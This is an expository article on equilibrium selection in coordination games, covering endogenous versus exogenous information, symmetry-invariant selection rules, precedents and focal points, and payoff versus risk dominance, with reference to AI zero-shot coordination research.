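# Endogenous and exogenous information in choosing among multiple equilibria

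## The coordination problem and two kinds of information that can solve it

Equilibrium selection is the branch of game theory that studies games with more than one stable outcome. In traffic, for example, everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, and either arrangement holds once drivers expect it. Players do well only if they expect the same outcome, and often they can't talk beforehand. A selection rule is any procedure that picks one of the outcomes. Some rules use only the game itself: the choices open to each player, what each player observes, and the payoffs from every combination of choices. Others use knowledge from outside the game, such as the names of the options, a partner's habits, or an announcement that everybody heard. Researchers who build AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners call information from inside the game endogenous and information from outside it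 exogenous.

### Games, equilibria and what best responses leave open

A formal game consists of two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A pure strategy specifies what a player does at every point where she has to choose. If she chooses only once, it is an action. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which randomises between pure strategies, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two actions. She values a mixed strategy by its expected payoff.

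With two players, a payoff matrix can show all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has an example with two people, A and B, who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which restaurant, as long as the other person is there. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
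|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the partner. If the partner chooses Luigi's, A's best response is Luigi's, and if the partner chooses Fabio's, it is Fabio's. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so that no player can gain by deviating alone. In symbols, for two players, the pair (s, t) is an equilibrium if u₁(s, t) ≥ u₁(s′, t) for every alternative s′ open to player 1, and u₂(s, t) ≥ u₂(s, t′) for every alternative t′ open to player 2.

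The dinner game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one per restaurant, and a third in which A and B each choose by tossing their own coin. If one player tosses a coin, either restaurant gives the other an expected payoff of ½, so neither player can improve on tossing, but they miss each other half the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed, and players often have several to choose among.

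Games like this are called coordination games. Players gain by fitting their choices together, and several combinations are stable. The choices need not be identical. If a phone call drops, for example, the two speakers reconnect only when one calls back and the other waits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the caller gets a payoff of 1 and the one who waits gets 2, because the caller pays for the call. This adds a mild conflict of interest, but both would still rather pay than not talk.

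Suppose A tries to choose a restaurant by reasoning alone. Luigi's is the better choice for her if she thinks B is more likely than not to go there, but B's choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do. She can consistently believe that B will go to Luigi's because he expects her to go there, that he expects this because he thinks she expects him to go, and so on. An equally consistent chain of beliefs supports Fabio's. Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if such a chain supports it, so both choices are rationalizable. A could therefore go to Luigi's and B to Fabio's, and they would fail to meet even though neither had made an error of reasoning.

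Making the players cleverer does not help much. Even if the matrix and both players' rationality are common knowledge (roughly, everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end), both chains of reasoning still hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, anyone who assumes that players will reach a particular equilibrium is relying on some mechanism that leads them all to expect it, and the definition of equilibrium does not supply one.

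People sometimes coordinate even when the payoffs don't favor any one equilibrium. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, so random guessing succeeds one time in a hundred. Humans often converge on 1, 50 or 100, even though matching on 37 would win the same prize.

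### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner version of the same problem, which much of the later AI work has borrowed. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without seeing what the other does. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

The game has ten pure equilibria, one for each lever, and each yields 1. It also has mixed equilibria, because if both players choose uniformly at random within the same group of levers, neither can gain by deviating. Counting both kinds, there are 1,023 equilibria, and one that uses k levers has an expected score of 1/k. Two strangers with nothing else to go on cannot coordinate on lever four rather than lever eight, or on one group of five rather than another. The only equilibrium that treats all the levers alike is the one in which both players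 choose uniformly among all ten. The second player then matches the first with probability 1/10, so the expected score is 0.1.

Lowering one lever's payoff from 1 to 0.9 helps the players coordinate, even though the change by itself makes the game slightly worse. Each player can now identify that lever from the payoffs alone and expect the other to do the same. If both pull it, they score 0.9 for certain. If both try for 1 instead, they have to guess among the other nine levers, and their expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11.

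The odd lever is the right choice because it is the only one that stands out. Choosing it together is the worst of the ten pure equilibria, and both players would prefer any of the other nine if they could agree on one. The odd lever would still be the right choice with a much lower payoff, as long as that payoff exceeded 1/9, the expected payoff from guessing among the nine levers that each yield 1. For example, a payoff of 0.2 would be enough, but 0.1 would not.

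This reasoning assumes that the partner sees things the same way. A player who pulls the 0.9 lever while her partner pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1 gets nothing. Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. Her expected payoff is then 0.9q from the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 from any other, so the 0.9 lever is better once q exceeds about 0.11. This threshold is low because a partner who tries for a 1 could pick any of nine levers. Hu and colleagues ensure that the players see things the same way by assuming that the agents' designers agree on a general learning method in advance. The method they propose, Other-Play, leads to the 0.9 lever.

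### The same levers with something added

Go back to the original game, in which all ten levers pay 1, and leave the payoffs exactly as they are.

Suppose somebody paints a big red arrow pointing at lever six. The arrow doesn't change the payoffs, but a player would be wrong to ignore it. If her partner pulls lever six with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, her expected score is p if she pulls lever six and (1 − p)/9 if she pulls any other lever. Lever six is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1/10, meaning whenever the arrow makes her partner at all more likely than chance to pull it. The partner can reason the same way, so two players who both see the arrow, and who each expect the other to take it as a hint, can raise their expected score from 0.1 to close to 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) used such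 an arrow to test agents built on large language models, in a game where the marked lever competes with one that pays 1.01.

Without the arrow, one player might still know that her partner pulled lever three yesterday. If he tends to repeat his choices, she should pull lever three. This works even if he doesn't know that anyone was watching, whereas an arrow that only one player can see is useless. If he instead thinks afresh each day about what others expect, yesterday's pull is a weaker guide, and it helps mainly if he knows that she knows about it.

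A loudspeaker in the room could also announce "lever eight". The players don't have to obey and get no reward for obeying. But each hears the announcement and knows that the other heard it, so each has good reason to expect the other to pull lever eight, which makes pulling it the best response. A number drawn from a hat would work equally well. Traffic lights work the same way, since drivers coordinate on the colour of the lamp even though it has no effect on how harmful a collision would be.

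In each of these cases, the matrix still has ten 1s on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the equilibria are the same 1,023. Only the equilibrium that a sensible player should expect has changed.

The two kinds of information can also conflict. This happens if the red arrow marks one of the nine levers that pay 1 in the version with the 0.9 lever. A player who reasons from the payoffs will pull the 0.9 lever because it is unique, while one who follows the arrow will pull the marked lever. If a player is sure that her partner will pull one of these two, the marked lever is the better bet when she thinks the chance that her partner will pull it is above 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. She cannot infer from the payoffs whether her partner will follow the arrow.

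### Where the line runs, and where the words come from

Endogenous information is what the abstract game contains: its payoffs, the available moves, what the players observe and how the situation changes from step to step, all without names. Exogenous information is anything outside the abstract game.

A thought experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) can be used to test whether information is endogenous. A client asks a game theorist how to play a game, and she begins by writing it down, choosing arbitrarily which player to call player 1 and what to name the strategies. A description is endogenous if it still applies however the players and strategies are named. If the client is the only player who could lose money, "the player who could lose money" passes this test, as does "the lever that pays 0.9". "Lever three" and "the lever with the arrow" fail it because they rely on labels,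 which are names, positions or pictures attached to an option without affecting payoffs.

It is hard in practice to present a game without labels. The language models that Hayler and colleagues used could not answer unless the levers were numbered, and the numbers then served as cues. In one game they therefore shuffled the numbers separately for each player, so that one player's lever 2 might be the other's lever 5.

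Whether information is endogenous or exogenous also depends on what the modeller includes in the game. If the game consists only of today's choice, yesterday's pull is exogenous. If both days form a single game of two rounds, in which each player observes the other's move after the first, the same fact is endogenous. This is a minor problem as long as anyone using the distinction states beforehand which game they mean.

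The wording in AI research goes back to Hu and colleagues. They were discussing Thomas Schelling's question of where two friends who have lost each other in New York should meet, and they observed that people can answer such questions because the problems come with "exogenous features", by which they meant action labels that carry meaning from a shared context. They defined their own problem, zero-shot coordination, as the special case in which the agents share no such features. Their motivating example was self-driving cars from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day and whose makers cannot settle each one in advance. A year later Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, supplied the other half of the pair. They contrasted approaches based on "exogenous information about agents' options" with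 their own, which uses only endogenous information from the abstract structure of the problem. (Economists also call a quantity endogenous when a model determines it, as opposed to taking it as given, and that is a different use of the word.)

Both groups were thinking mainly about the options. Treutlein and colleagues do mention social conventions, such as which side of the street to drive on, but they treat training on data about other agents' behaviour as a separate line of work. They do so because an agent trained on such data learns to fit in with whatever its partners already do, whereas they wanted a method that all the agents could adopt together. But this separation is hard to defend when classifying information, because the one-day game does not include the fact that a partner pulled lever three yesterday, just as it does not include the red arrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy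 makes the broader distinction without using the words "endogenous" or "exogenous". It contrasts clues that players could derive from the game model alone with information that the formal description leaves out, such as the names of strategies and the players' past common experiences.

On this wider reading, exogenous information comes in three kinds: labels on the options, facts about the players (who they are, where they come from and what they did before), and outside signals that the players share, like the loudspeaker. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book on convention built on Schelling, arrived at a similar list. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his view, an option can come to stand out through its intrinsic properties, precedent or explicit agreement. Signals can also be nonverbal. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents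 that coordinate through shared attention, a cue that arises during play and can still help when the structure of the task gives no further guidance.

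## What payoffs alone cannot settle

A rule that uses only endogenous information must give the same advice however someone writes the game down. Game theorists have an exact test for this, and no rule that passes it can choose between two equilibria that differ only in name.

### The renaming test

Two people who write down the dinner game with different names are looking at the same game if some renaming turns one matrix into the other. Such a renaming is an isomorphism. Formally, an isomorphism from a game G to a game G′ is a one-to-one map φ from the actions in G to the actions in G′. It has to keep each player's actions together, so that it also pairs every player i in G with a player j in G′. It also has to preserve payoffs, so that for every combination of actions a,

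uᵢ(a) = u′ⱼ(φ(a)).

A symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines the notion for finite games with any number of players. Swapping the two restaurants for both A and B is a symmetry of the dinner game because it leaves the matrix unchanged, but swapping them for A alone is not, because A and B would then score by going to different places.

Nash's definition also covers less obvious cases, such as Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The players' roles seem opposite only because "match" depends on how the two sides are named. If the players trade places and one of them also swaps heads for tails, the payoffs stay the same. A narrower textbook definition requires that players can trade places without any relabelling, so it excludes Matching Pennies.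 *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) surveys the variants and works out how they are related.

Let F be a selection rule, so that F(G) is the combination of strategies it picks in G. The rule passes the test if F(φ(G)) = φ(F(G)) for every game and every renaming. In other words, renaming the game changes the names in the rule's answer in the same way and changes nothing else. The rule "take the top row" fails this test. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this kind of invariance a basic requirement of the selection theory in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

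They also ignored changes of scale. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her best responses, so they treated the result as the same game. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, object that this discards information players can use. If every match pays 1 to one player and 2 to the other, the players can easily tell who is who, although rescaling the payoffs would make them look alike. What counts as endogenous therefore depends a little on which changes a theorist ignores.

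### Why identical equilibria stay tied

Suppose a rule F passes the test and gives a single answer s in some game G, and let φ be a symmetry of G. Renaming G by φ gives G back, so F must give s again. But the test requires the answer for the renamed game to be φ(s), so φ(s) = s. This holds for every symmetry of G, so if a symmetry maps one action to another, s must give both the same probability.

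In the dinner game, exchanging the restaurants turns "both go to Luigi's" into "both go to Fabio's" and vice versa. Neither equilibrium stays the same, so F can't select either. The only equilibrium left is the one in which each player tosses a coin. A rule could return a set of equilibria instead, but the set would have to include both restaurants or neither, so the players couldn't use it to choose between them.

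At least one equilibrium always remains to choose from, because Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. His proof starts from any combination of mixed strategies and has each player shift some probability towards the actions that would earn her more than her current mix, in proportion to the gain. A combination is an equilibrium exactly when this adjustment leaves it unchanged. Because the adjustment depends only on payoffs, it turns a combination that treats interchangeable actions alike into another one that does. These symmetric combinations form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one of them unchanged.

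Nobody can force a player to toss a coin, and she may just go to Luigi's. But if B has no idea why she would prefer it, he can predict her choice no better than a coin toss, so choosing it outright doesn't help. In some cases symmetric play is unavoidable. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of self-driving cars that all run the same software, and an agent with no memory that faces the same situation twice without realising it.

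The players miss each other because they randomise separately, not because of symmetry alone. A single coin toss that both can see would also treat the restaurants alike, but it would bring the players together, just as the loudspeaker does with the levers.

The test can also leave more than one answer. Tewolde and colleagues use a game much like the levers, in which two players each choose a colour. Matching on yellow, blue or green gives each player 12 points, matching on red gives each 10, and a mismatch gives nothing. The game has fifteen equilibria, and in those that respect its symmetries the three 12-point colours are equally likely. If each player chooses red with probability r and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other colours, the expected payoff is 10r² + 4(1 − r)². The equilibria of this form are at r = 1, r = 0 and r = 2/7, with expected payoffs of 10, 4 and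 about 2.9. To settle on red, the players need a further principle, such as "take the best of what is left".

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a principle like this a meta-norm. This one refers only to payoffs, so it passes the renaming test, but the players must already share it, and nothing in the matrix guarantees that they do. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe Harsanyi and Selten's theory as an attempt to write down one complete meta-norm in a book, and add that other such books are possible.

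### When each player has a favourite

In a variant of the dinner game, A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other place, and 0 for eating alone. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

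Each player can now tell the restaurants apart, because she prefers one of them. But swapping the players and the restaurants together leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that passes the test must give A and B the same advice, stated without naming players or restaurants. "Go to your favourite" sends them to different places, and so does "go to your partner's favourite".

In the remaining equilibrium, each player goes to their favourite restaurant with probability p. If A goes to Luigi's, she meets B there with probability 1 − p and expects 2(1 − p). If she goes to Fabio's, she expects p. She is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives p = 2/3. The players then meet at Luigi's with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at Fabio's with the same probability, so they meet 4/9 of the time. Each earns 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3 on average.

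The mixed equilibrium is worse for both players than giving in, since even the less lucky player gets 1 in either pure equilibrium. Both would do better by tossing fair coins, because they would then meet half the time and earn 3/4 each on average. But that isn't an equilibrium, because against a partner who tosses a fair coin, going to one's favourite yields 1 on average and going to the alternative yields only 1/2.

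However, players who each try to break the symmetry on their own can end up worse off. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which each player can yield or press on. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one presses on, she gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both press on, each gets −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player yields with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average. If each player instead aims for the pure equilibrium that is best for her, both press on and get −10.

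A payoff matrix can also make a game look more symmetric than it is. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* discusses a two-player game whose matrix stays the same when the players trade places, and then adds an order of moves. If both players know that player 1 chooses first, the game is no longer symmetric, and the paper suggests, citing experimental evidence, that play is then more likely to settle on one particular equilibrium. The order of moves is endogenous information because it is part of the game, but the matrix doesn't show it.

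### Turning a lucky match into a precedent

Players who meet repeatedly have another way to coordinate. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied partners with identical preferences who play the same coordination game repeatedly and have no common names for the options. Without common names, as Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, a player has to treat alike any options that nothing has yet distinguished, and two players in the same position have to use the same strategy. Within those limits, the players choose whatever earns them most over the whole series.

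With two options, each player tosses a coin every round until their choices match, which takes two rounds on average. From then on, each can refer back to that match and repeat the choice that worked.

Players can coordinate more easily with three options than with two. They choose at random in the first round and repeat their choices if they match. If they don't match, both switch to the third option, which neither has chosen, so they are certain to match from the second round onwards. With two options, a mismatch leaves the players only the labels "mine" and "yours" to tell the options apart, and each label refers to a different option for each player.

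People can use this kind of reasoning, up to a point. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy (2000), who gave pairs of players a disk with identical sectors on both sides. Each player picked a sector, the experimenters marked the picks without showing whose was whose, and both players then tried to pick the same sector for money. Players often did what the theory recommends when there were three sectors, but failed to when there were nine. If the marked sectors have two others between them on one side and five on the other, every sector has a mirror image except the middle one of the five, which is easy to miss. In a later experiment, Blume and Gneezy found that some players had difficulty because they were unsure whether their partner would notice it.

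Precedents also help when the players have different favourites. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) studies repeated games, including the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1. Both players follow the same strategy, randomising until one happens to go to her favourite while the other gives way. That outcome distinguishes the player who got her way from the one who did not, so they can safely do different things afterwards.

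What the players plan to do after their first match affects how long they take to reach it. If the winner of that match keeps her favourite for good, each player has a reason to hold out. As players become extremely patient, they insist on their favourites in nearly every round and wait so long for a match that each averages only about 1 per round. If they plan to alternate instead, winning the first match hardly matters, so they can mix almost evenly, match quickly and average close to 1.5. In the laboratory, Kuzmics and colleagues found that players overwhelmingly took turns, even in three-person versions where several rotations would have worked equally well.

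### Does a precedent belong to the game?

A precedent, such as yesterday's pull of a lever, is endogenous if all the rounds together count as one game, because the rule "do again what worked" can be stated without naming any option. But this depends on an easily overlooked restriction that renamings must give each option the same name in every round.

The payoff in round two depends only on whether the players match in round two. Swapping the restaurants' names from the second round onwards, but not in the first, therefore changes no payoff. If such a renaming is allowed, "the same restaurant as yesterday" becomes interchangeable with "the other one". So a precedent works only if both players recognise an option when they see it again. People can almost certainly recognise a restaurant, and a modeller can reasonably include this in what the players observe. Goyal and Janssen adapt an example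 from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show what happens when players don't recognise options in the same way. One player calls her options TOP and BOTTOM. The other uses the word TOTTOM, which means TOP until a certain date and BOTTOM afterwards. Both resolve to stick to what worked, and after that date each accuses the other of switching.

Goyal and Janssen's main objection applies even when the names of the options stay fixed. After a match on one of two options, the players can repeat it for ever or alternate between the two. Either plan, if both follow it, produces a match every round and earns the same payoff. If one player expects repetition and the other expects alternation, they miss in the next round. A longer record doesn't remove the problem, because any finite record fits many plans. The problem doesn't arise with three options, because the two untried options are still indistinguishable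 after a match, so only repeating is safe. It returns with four, because a miss leaves two tried options and two untried ones, and randomising within either pair gives the same chance of a match. They conclude that rational players need some convention already in place before they can learn a new one.

Repeating a precedent seems natural, but taking turns came just as naturally to the players in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiments, where the payoffs gave them a reason to share. In a pure matching game, the payoffs favour neither repeating nor taking turns. A precedent can therefore be endogenous even when the rule for continuing it is not.

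### Measuring what labels add

Symmetries also show how much outside information a set of labels supplies. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call an assignment of labels to the options a frame, which can also label the players. Every renaming that preserves payoffs counts as a symmetry until the players see the labels, after which it must also respect the labels. The remaining symmetries sort the options into groups, and a player can tell the groups apart but not the options within a group.

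Two players have to match on one of four objects, all worth the same. There are 24 ways to reorder the objects without changing the game. If one object is round and the others are square, only 6 of these reorderings remain. If two are round and two are square, and everybody regards round as the more obvious choice, 4 remain. If all four have familiar names, the only one left is the reordering that keeps every object in place.

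| Labels | Groups the players can tell apart | Equilibria that respect the groups | Best chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | one group of four | 1 | 1/4 |
| One odd, three alike | one and three | 3 | 1 |
| Two pairs, familiar | two and two | 3 | 1/2 |
| Two pairs, unfamiliar | one group of four | 1 | 1/4 |
| All different, familiar | four singles | 15 | 1 |
| All different, unfamiliar | one group of four | 1 | 1/4 |

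Labels are unfamiliar here when players can tell them apart but share no view about which comes first. Players can still coordinate on an odd one out, because they can identify it as "the shape that appears once" even if they have never seen it before. Two pairs of unfamiliar shapes don't help them coordinate, because each shape appears twice.

The number of equilibria rises as labels are added because labels make more agreements possible, but they don't determine which one the players reach. With four familiar names, the players can be sure of matching only if they also share a ranking of the names. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics therefore define a focal point as an equilibrium that respects the groups and that some meta-norm singles out. They leave open what the meta-norms are, so their theory describes which agreements labels make possible but doesn't predict which label people will choose.

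The measure is closer to a partial ordering than a quantity. One frame is finer than another if it splits the other's groups further, but a frame that sorts four objects by colour and one that sorts them by shape may each split the other's groups, and then neither contains more information. Combining two frames never loses information when the labels are familiar, but Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics argue that it can when they are unfamiliar. In their example with five objects, two share one shape, two share another and the fifth has its own shape. The colours also form two pairs and leave the same object alone, but they pair the others differently. Either attribute by itself picks out the fifth object. But the five combinations of shape and colour are all different, so on their account nothing stands out when the attributes are combined. This seems to be an artefact of treating each combination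 as a single label, because a player who looks at shape and colour separately can still see that only one object shares neither with any other.

### Finding the symmetries

This all assumes that players can identify a game's symmetries, which is not always easy. Comparing actions two at a time, as in the appendix of Crawford and Haller's paper, can give a different result from looking for a renaming of the whole game. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show this with a game in which each player has six actions. Pairwise comparison sorts each player's actions into two groups of three, and the best equilibrium that respects those groups has a payoff of 1. But no single renaming of the game carries out all the pairwise exchanges at once. The true symmetries leave some actions unique, and two of these form an equilibrium with a payoff of 4.

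Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in general, deciding whether a game has a nontrivial symmetry is as hard as deciding whether a network's nodes can be rearranged without changing which positions are linked. Deciding whether two games are isomorphic is as hard as deciding whether two networks are. At the time, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for either network problem, although most experts doubted that these problems are among the hardest in the class NP. The results hold even for two-player games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The task becomes manageable when each player has only a few actions, or when the only symmetries of interest exchange players without renaming actions.

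Requiring an equilibrium to respect a given list of symmetries adds essentially nothing to the worst-case difficulty of finding one in games generally. In a game with common payoffs, however, the requirement makes the problem much harder. The highest entry in the payoff table is always an equilibrium, so one can find an equilibrium by scanning the table, but finding one that respects the symmetries is as hard as a broad class of problems that people solve by gradient descent, the method of improving a solution in small steps. A large number of symmetries makes the problem easier again, because few groups of interchangeable actions remain. The colour game, for example, has four actions but only one unknown, the probability of red.

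For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Tewolde and colleagues found an efficient way to compute an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries without first identifying them. The equilibria of such a game form a convex set, and the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities gives interchangeable actions equal probability. Coordination games have no such shortcut. An agent that overlooks a symmetry in one may think an option is unique when it isn't, and choose it even though its partner has no reason to do the same.

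The definition also requires payoffs to match exactly. Tewolde and colleagues consider a case where yellow, blue and green pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1. The three colours are no longer symmetric, and a rule that takes the highest payoff selects green. But if the players are even slightly unsure of the payoffs, they may not agree on which colour pays the most. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Eric van Damme's argument that such small uncertainties may be reason enough for both to choose red, which pays only 10 but is impossible to confuse with the others.

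## Rules that choose an equilibrium from the payoffs

When equilibria differ in their payoffs, a rule can pass the renaming test and still choose one of them. Game theorists have proposed several such rules. The two best known, payoff dominance and risk dominance, often choose different equilibria.

### The stag hunt

Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. In a two-player version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

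| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, so here the one where both hunt stag is payoff dominant.

Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating. Write dᵢ(s) for the amount player i loses if she alone departs from equilibrium s. When two players have two actions each, s risk dominates s′ if

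d₁(s) × d₂(s) > d₁(s′) × d₂(s′).

A hunter who switches to hare while her partner hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4, so each player loses 1 by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium, and the product of the two losses is 1. A hunter who switches to stag while her partner hunts hare gets 0 instead of 3, so each player loses 3 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium, and the product is 9. Hare risk dominates stag because its product is larger.

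These losses measure risk because they determine how confident a player must be that her partner will hunt stag before she does so herself. If B hunts stag with probability p, A expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth choosing only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt either should hunt hare, since stag would give her only 2 on average. When the two players' payoffs differ, each has her own threshold. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that the product formula then selects stag exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.5, so the formula selects hare.

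Harsanyi and Selten also derived the formula from four axioms. One requires the choice of equilibrium to depend only on the players' best responses, and payoff dominance violates it. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 2 whenever her partner hunts hare. She can't influence this bonus, so her best responses and the deviation losses of 1 and 3 stay the same. But each hunter now gets 5 when both hunt hare, which makes that the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The two rules use different features of the same matrix, and the matrix alone doesn't determine which features should count.

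### Harsanyi and Selten's general theory

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten set out to give every game exactly one solution. They assumed "endogenous expectations", meaning that the solution should depend only on the game's mathematical structure and not on the context in which people play it.

Their procedure begins by simplifying the game. They assume that players choose every action by mistake with some tiny probability, separate out any parts of the game that they can solve independently, and remove actions that are best responses to a narrower range of beliefs than some alternative. They then compare the remaining candidate equilibria by payoff dominance, and use risk dominance only where payoff dominance does not rank them. In the stag hunt, their theory therefore selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag.

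For games with more players or actions, they define risk dominance through the tracing procedure, which turns players' initial guesses about each other into an equilibrium. The guesses come from the game itself. In the stag hunt, A imagines that B already knows the solution and assigns probability z to that solution being stag. She will hunt stag only if z is above 3/4. B doesn't know her z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so he expects her to hunt stag with probability 1/4. A reasons about B in the same way.

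The tracing procedure then moves a weight t gradually from 0 to 1. At each stage, a player's payoff is

t × (payoff against the partner's current plan) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the initial guess).

At t = 0 the players respond only to their guesses. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 1/4, hunting stag is worth 1 and hunting hare is worth 3, so both plan to hunt hare. Neither has a reason to change as t increases, so both end up hunting hare.

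Now suppose the players' initial guesses differ. A thinks B will hunt stag with probability 0.9, and B thinks A will with probability 0.6. A starts with stag, which is worth 3.6 to her, and B starts with hare, because stag is worth only 2.4 to him. As t rises, A gives more weight to B's actual plan, and at t = 1/6 the value of stag to her falls to 3, the value of hare. B would have switched to stag at t = 0.375, but A switches to hare first, so both end up hunting hare. If B had started at 0.72, he would have switched at about t = 0.11, and both would have hunted stag. The outcome depends on who changes plan first, which depends on the initial guesses. Players who use this procedure must therefore agree on how to form those guesses as well as on how to revise them.

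Harsanyi and Selten were uneasy about ranking payoff dominance above risk dominance. They were troubled by a version of the stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both take the risk and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with having the players agree to take the risk. A player who intends to play safe also wants her partner to take the risk, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore propose the risky equilibrium whatever she intended to do, so her partner learns nothing from the proposal. Harsanyi and Selten accepted in their postscript that talking might not help, and that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is part of rationality has to build it into the definition of rationality.

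According to *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (2014), Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance after thinking further about this game, because the principle gives a player no reason to choose her part of the better equilibrium. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he replaced it with a theory that selects the equilibrium most likely to emerge. He estimates each equilibrium's probability from measures of how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. Van Damme describes this as comparing all the equilibria at once to find the least risky, without considering which has the highest payoffs.

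Players lack a reason to choose one equilibrium even in games where the answer looks obvious, such as one where they get 2 each for matching on one option and 1 each for matching on the other. Yet *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* cites an experiment in which more than 96 per cent of players coordinated on the better option. It proposes that people reason as if their partner will anticipate their choice and respond as well as possible. In the stag hunt, that assumption means hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3, so both players hunt stag. A player who assumes that her partner chooses at random will hunt hare. Both assumptions are general and neither refers to labels, but they lead to different equilibria.

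### Small doubts about the payoffs

Global games offer a different argument for risk dominance. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two actions each, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

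In the stag hunt, for example, suppose the value of a hare, h, is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5. Hunting stag still yields 4 to each hunter if both do it and 0 to a hunter who does it alone. Each hunter receives a private estimate of h that is off by at most 0.1, and the two errors are independent.

A hunter who estimates hare's payoff to be above 4 should hunt hare, because its average payoff is more than the most stag can pay. If her estimate is below 0, she should hunt stag, which pays at least 0. Between these values, her choice depends on what she expects her partner to do.

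Now suppose the players know that anyone with an estimate above some number k will hunt hare. If a hunter's estimate is exactly k, her partner's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so he hunts stag with probability at most 1/2. Stag is therefore worth at most 2 to her, while hare is worth k. If k is greater than 2, she should hunt hare, and so should someone whose estimate is slightly lower. This lowers the boundary, and repeating the argument lowers it further until it reaches 2. The same argument in reverse, starting from 0, shows that players with estimates below 2 must hunt stag.

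So each hunter hunts stag if they estimate a hare's value, h, to be below 2, and hare if they estimate it to be above 2. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at h = 2, because a hunter who deviates loses 4 − h at the stag equilibrium and h at the hare equilibrium. When a hare is worth 3, both hunters' estimates are close to 3, so both hunt hare.

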